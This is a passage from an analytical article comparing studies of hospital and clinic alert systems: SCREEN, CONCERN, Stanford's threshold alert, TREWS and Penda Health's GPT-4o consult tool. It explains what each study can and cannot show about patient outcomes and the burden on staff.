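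The true benefit could well be smaller than the adjusted result, which amounts to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 among the 29,442 with visible alerts. Only 4,299 of those patients triggered an alert. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of them had intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of patients with silent alerts, a difference of about 330 patients. If fluids were the main reason for the benefit, they would have had to prevent nearly one death for every two of these additional patients. Doctors also gave more antibiotics and may have watched flagged patients more closely, so this does not prove the estimate wrong.

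Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for not discussing the tiny difference in crude death rates. It also objects to the article's conclusion that screening reduced 90-day mortality, because the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 30 counted as a survivor.

The additional arrest calls, kidney treatment and infections could be side effects of more treatment or, like the crude death rates, they could reflect sicker patients later in the trial. New drug-resistant organisms became slightly less common, which counts against antibiotic overuse as a simple explanation. SCREEN is still the largest randomised test of ward sepsis alerts described here, and its main result is favourable.

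The qSOFA rule needs no machine learning. The North Carolina study of the first Epic Sepsis Model compared it with qSOFA and two other simple rules on the same patients' records, and found the Epic model less timely. A comparison like this can show which method flags patients sooner, but not which saves more lives, because it does not compare patients whose doctors received one kind of alert with patients whose doctors received the other. A simple rule could help more patients than a more accurate model if staff act on the rule's alerts and ignore the model's.

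### A score built from nurses' records

CONCERN, a system from Columbia University, uses nurses' behaviour as its main evidence. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take readings more often and write more comments, but colleagues rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly score, which Liu says is shown to the care team as green, yellow or red. This alerts doctors to a nurse's concern that they might otherwise miss.

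A year-long trial of CONCERN covered 60,893 hospital stays. Its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a cluster-randomised design, in which researchers assign groups of patients instead of individuals. This suits a display for a whole team, because a nurse who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently. However, the groups can differ by chance even when each contains thousands of patients.

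Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the risk of death was more than 35% lower with CONCERN, and that hospital stays were over half a day shorter. The precise figure, 35.6%, is the reduction in risk at any given moment of a hospital stay, not the share of deaths prevented. The absolute reduction depends on how many patients would otherwise have died. If that were 2%, a reduction of about a third would mean roughly seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

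Patients in the CONCERN group were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, although the goal in the protocol was to reduce unexpected transfers. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that staff moved sick patients sooner. Columbia also reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, but that figure deserves less weight because the protocol's summary does not list sepsis among the planned outcomes.

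This is the strongest result for a display that interrupts nobody, and it is evidence that a passive score can be useful. It may not apply to other passive scores, because few of them show doctors what nurses think. CONCERN also has an unusual theoretical weakness, because if a green score led nurses to check a patient less often, the software would have fewer signs of concern to detect and the score would stay green.

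### Interrupting doctors or sending them a message

BETTER CARE-HF compared two ways of prompting cardiologists to prescribe mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, drugs that prolong life in some patients with heart failure but that doctors often fail to prescribe. The researchers randomly assigned 180 cardiologists, who had 2,211 eligible outpatients between them, to see an interruptive alert during the patient's visit, receive a monthly message listing several patients, or receive neither.

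| | Patients newly prescribed the drug |
|---|---|
| Alert during the visit | 29.6% |
| Monthly message | 15.6% |
| Neither | 11.7% |

The alert led to one additional prescription for every 5.6 patients. The message led to far fewer, perhaps because it arrived when the patient was not there and the doctor had to remember it later. *Visit Volume and Effectiveness of Electronic Tools to Improve HF Care* (American College of Cardiology, 2023) reports that the alert had the greatest effect among cardiologists who saw the most patients, which suggests that being busy is not enough to make doctors ignore alerts.

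Unlike sepsis alerts, these alerts appeared only for patients eligible for a drug of known benefit and with no recorded reason to avoid it, so the advice was usually sound. The trial took place in outpatient clinics and measured prescriptions, not deaths or hospital admissions.

A trial of suicide-risk screening supports the same conclusion. 2 Minute Medicine's *interruptive clinical decision supports may be more sensitive for suicide screening* reports that interruptive alerts prompted more in-person assessments than a passive display. An interruption therefore works well when the clinician can do one specific, useful thing at that moment. In the kidney trial, prescribers also saw a pop-up, but it gave them no clear way to help the patient.

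### Before-and-after studies of separate teams

Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British district hospital. A new monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

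Like the New Jersey study of automatic calls, this before-and-after comparison cannot show that the system caused the improvement. The hospital may have had different patients or a milder winter in the second period. The system also introduced new monitoring equipment along with a new recipient for the alerts, and better readings might have helped even if they had gone to the bedside nurse.

*Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* evaluates the BioButton, the sensor that UC Davis abandoned. It compares patients treated before and after a hospital introduced the sensor and changed how staff responded. All 1,120 patients were seen by an emergency response team and then went to intensive care. The in-hospital death rate was 11.5% before these changes and 7.8% after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

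Even if this result is not due to chance, it is hard to interpret because of how the patients were selected. Patients in the later group were less ill when they reached intensive care. Staff may have noticed their decline earlier, as the hospital intended. But if the new workflow also sent some patients to intensive care who would have recovered on the ward, including them would lower the group's death rate even if no lives were saved.

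A comparison of Kaiser's hospitals with and without the programme would measure the combined effect of the central nurses and the model. A hospital that hires experienced nurses to look for deteriorating patients might save lives even if it gave them a simple score instead of a machine-learned one.

### What happened at Stanford's threshold

Gallo and colleagues used a stronger observational method at Stanford, a regression discontinuity design. The alert fired at a score of 65, and a patient who scores 64 is probably much like one who scores 66. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert and the response to it are therefore the most likely cause. The researchers found no abrupt change at the threshold in the patient characteristics they measured, which supports this reasoning.

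The main analysis covered 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to the four units. It counted a visit from the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest as an escalation in care. For patients at the threshold, the risk of an escalation fell by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be very large or barely noticeable.

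The method applies only near the threshold, so it does not show whether the alert helped patients who scored 85, and a hospital that moved the threshold to 50 could not assume the same benefit. It also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the meeting between nurse and doctor that followed it. A hospital could hold such meetings without any software, for patients nurses were worried about.

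The choice of outcome also matters. Stanford counted fewer rapid response team visits as a success, while in New Jersey visits rose by design and deaths fell. Either change could be good for patients. At Stanford, the nurse and doctor may have treated problems before anyone needed the team, but they may also have handled some patients who would have been better off with a visit. Death rates would help distinguish these possibilities, but 963 patients are too few to measure a modest change.

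### Two sepsis alerts with encouraging results

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health, ran for two years at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that it produced alerts on nearly 32,000 cases. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of them and confirmed 38% as sepsis. The developers attribute this response partly to the display, which showed what had triggered each alert.

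A high evaluation rate is an achievement, given how often clinicians dismiss other alerts, but it does not show that they evaluated the alerts well. Researchers later identified 9,805 cases of sepsis from the records, of which the system had flagged 82%, or about 8,000. Clinicians, however, had confirmed roughly 11,000 cases. Some of the extra cases may be sepsis that the researchers' definition missed, but others may be patients whom clinicians wrongly accepted as septic because of the alert.

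Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others, including those whose clinicians dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never addressed it. A doctor who quickly confirms sepsis will naturally order antibiotics sooner than one who thinks the patient has something else. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, but an obvious case is still easier to confirm. The comparison therefore shows what happens when doctors respond promptly, but doesn't measure the effect of turning on the alert in a hospital.

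Researchers evaluated a digital sepsis alert in several north-west London hospitals. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a short summary from the study's public funder, reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among flagged patients. These patients were also 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. A 14% relative reduction would mean 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients if 10% would otherwise have died, but about 3 fewer if 2% would have.

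*Digital innovation in healthcare* describes a better way to study such alerts without random assignment. The researchers compared four English hospital trusts that changed their practices at different times. Two introduced digital sepsis screening, one introduced screening on paper, and the control introduced an electronic record without a screening tool. If deaths fell equally at all four, the cause would probably be something national. If they fell at the digital trusts but not at the paper one, the software would be a more likely explanation than screening itself. However, four trusts is a very small sample, and each could have changed something else in the same year.

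### Traffic-light alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to check the clinician's notes during the visit. The clinics differ from hospital wards in that most patients go home the same day, but Penda has tested the placement of alerts more carefully than many hospitals have.

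*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of output. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can then leave the decision unchanged.

Timing mattered as much as colour. An earlier version ran only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another red alert, until the engineers removed the loop.

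Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool and ran it silently for the others. In the first month, clinicians who could see red alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. It then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their response rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell substantially.

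Independent physicians reviewed a sample from all 39,849 visits in the study and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. But the reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

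A team mostly from outside Penda then tested the tool's effect on patients in a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without the tool, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show a benefit, though it could easily have missed a small one.

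Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified.

False alarms are a plausible reason why clinicians on hospital wards ignore alerts. But clinicians at Penda often failed to follow red alerts that were nearly always reasonable, so accuracy alone is not enough to get clinicians to act on alerts. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the earlier study, in which responses improved only after coaching. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but clinicians would not necessarily be more willing to follow it.

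The main outcome could also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her find a heart murmur in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. A missed defect might not have caused any problem within 14 days, in which case catching it would not have changed the trial's result. One case does not show how often the tool helps, but it shows why 14 days may be too short to measure that.

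### Separating the model from the staff

| Placement | Effect on burden | Effect on patients | What the studies cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up for prescribers | Heavy when every prescriber sees it | No overall benefit from kidney alerts, and possible harm at two hospitals | Little, since the alert was the only planned difference |
| Passive display for the whole team | No interruptions | Fewer deaths with CONCERN | The model and the nurses' judgement behind it |
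| Alert to ward nurses and doctors | About one in seven patients triggered an alert in SCREEN | Fewer deaths after adjustment | The alert and the treatment instructions that came with it |
| Joint review by nurse and doctor | Two people's time for each alert | Fewer escalations near Stanford's threshold | The alert and the meeting |
| Separate response team | Less for ward staff, more for the team | Fewer deaths in some before-and-after studies | The model, the additional staff and other changes over time |

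There is much less evidence on the burden on staff than on outcomes. Pausing repeat alerts certainly reduces their number, and having a separate team reduces bedside nurses' work. But none of these studies randomly assigned wards to different recipients and measured how much time staff spent on alerts. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* and found that only 15% of those with alerts measured alert fatigue. Only six of the trials mentioned what other decision support the hospital used, although a new alert may work differently for a nurse who already gets twenty.

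In 44% of those trials, other changes accompanied the software, most often staff education. Studies of manual sepsis screening have the same problem. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviewed 17 studies, 11 of which combined screening with other changes, such as a new treatment protocol. Hospitals have good reason to combine them, since an alert is unlikely to help if staff haven't agreed how to respond to it. But a hospital that buys only the software can't be sure of getting the same result.

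A trial could separate the effect of the model from that of the response team by assigning some wards an additional response team that uses the new model, others the same team using a simple score such as NEWS, and others the model without the additional team. If the two groups with the team did equally well, the hospital should spend money on nurses before a better model.
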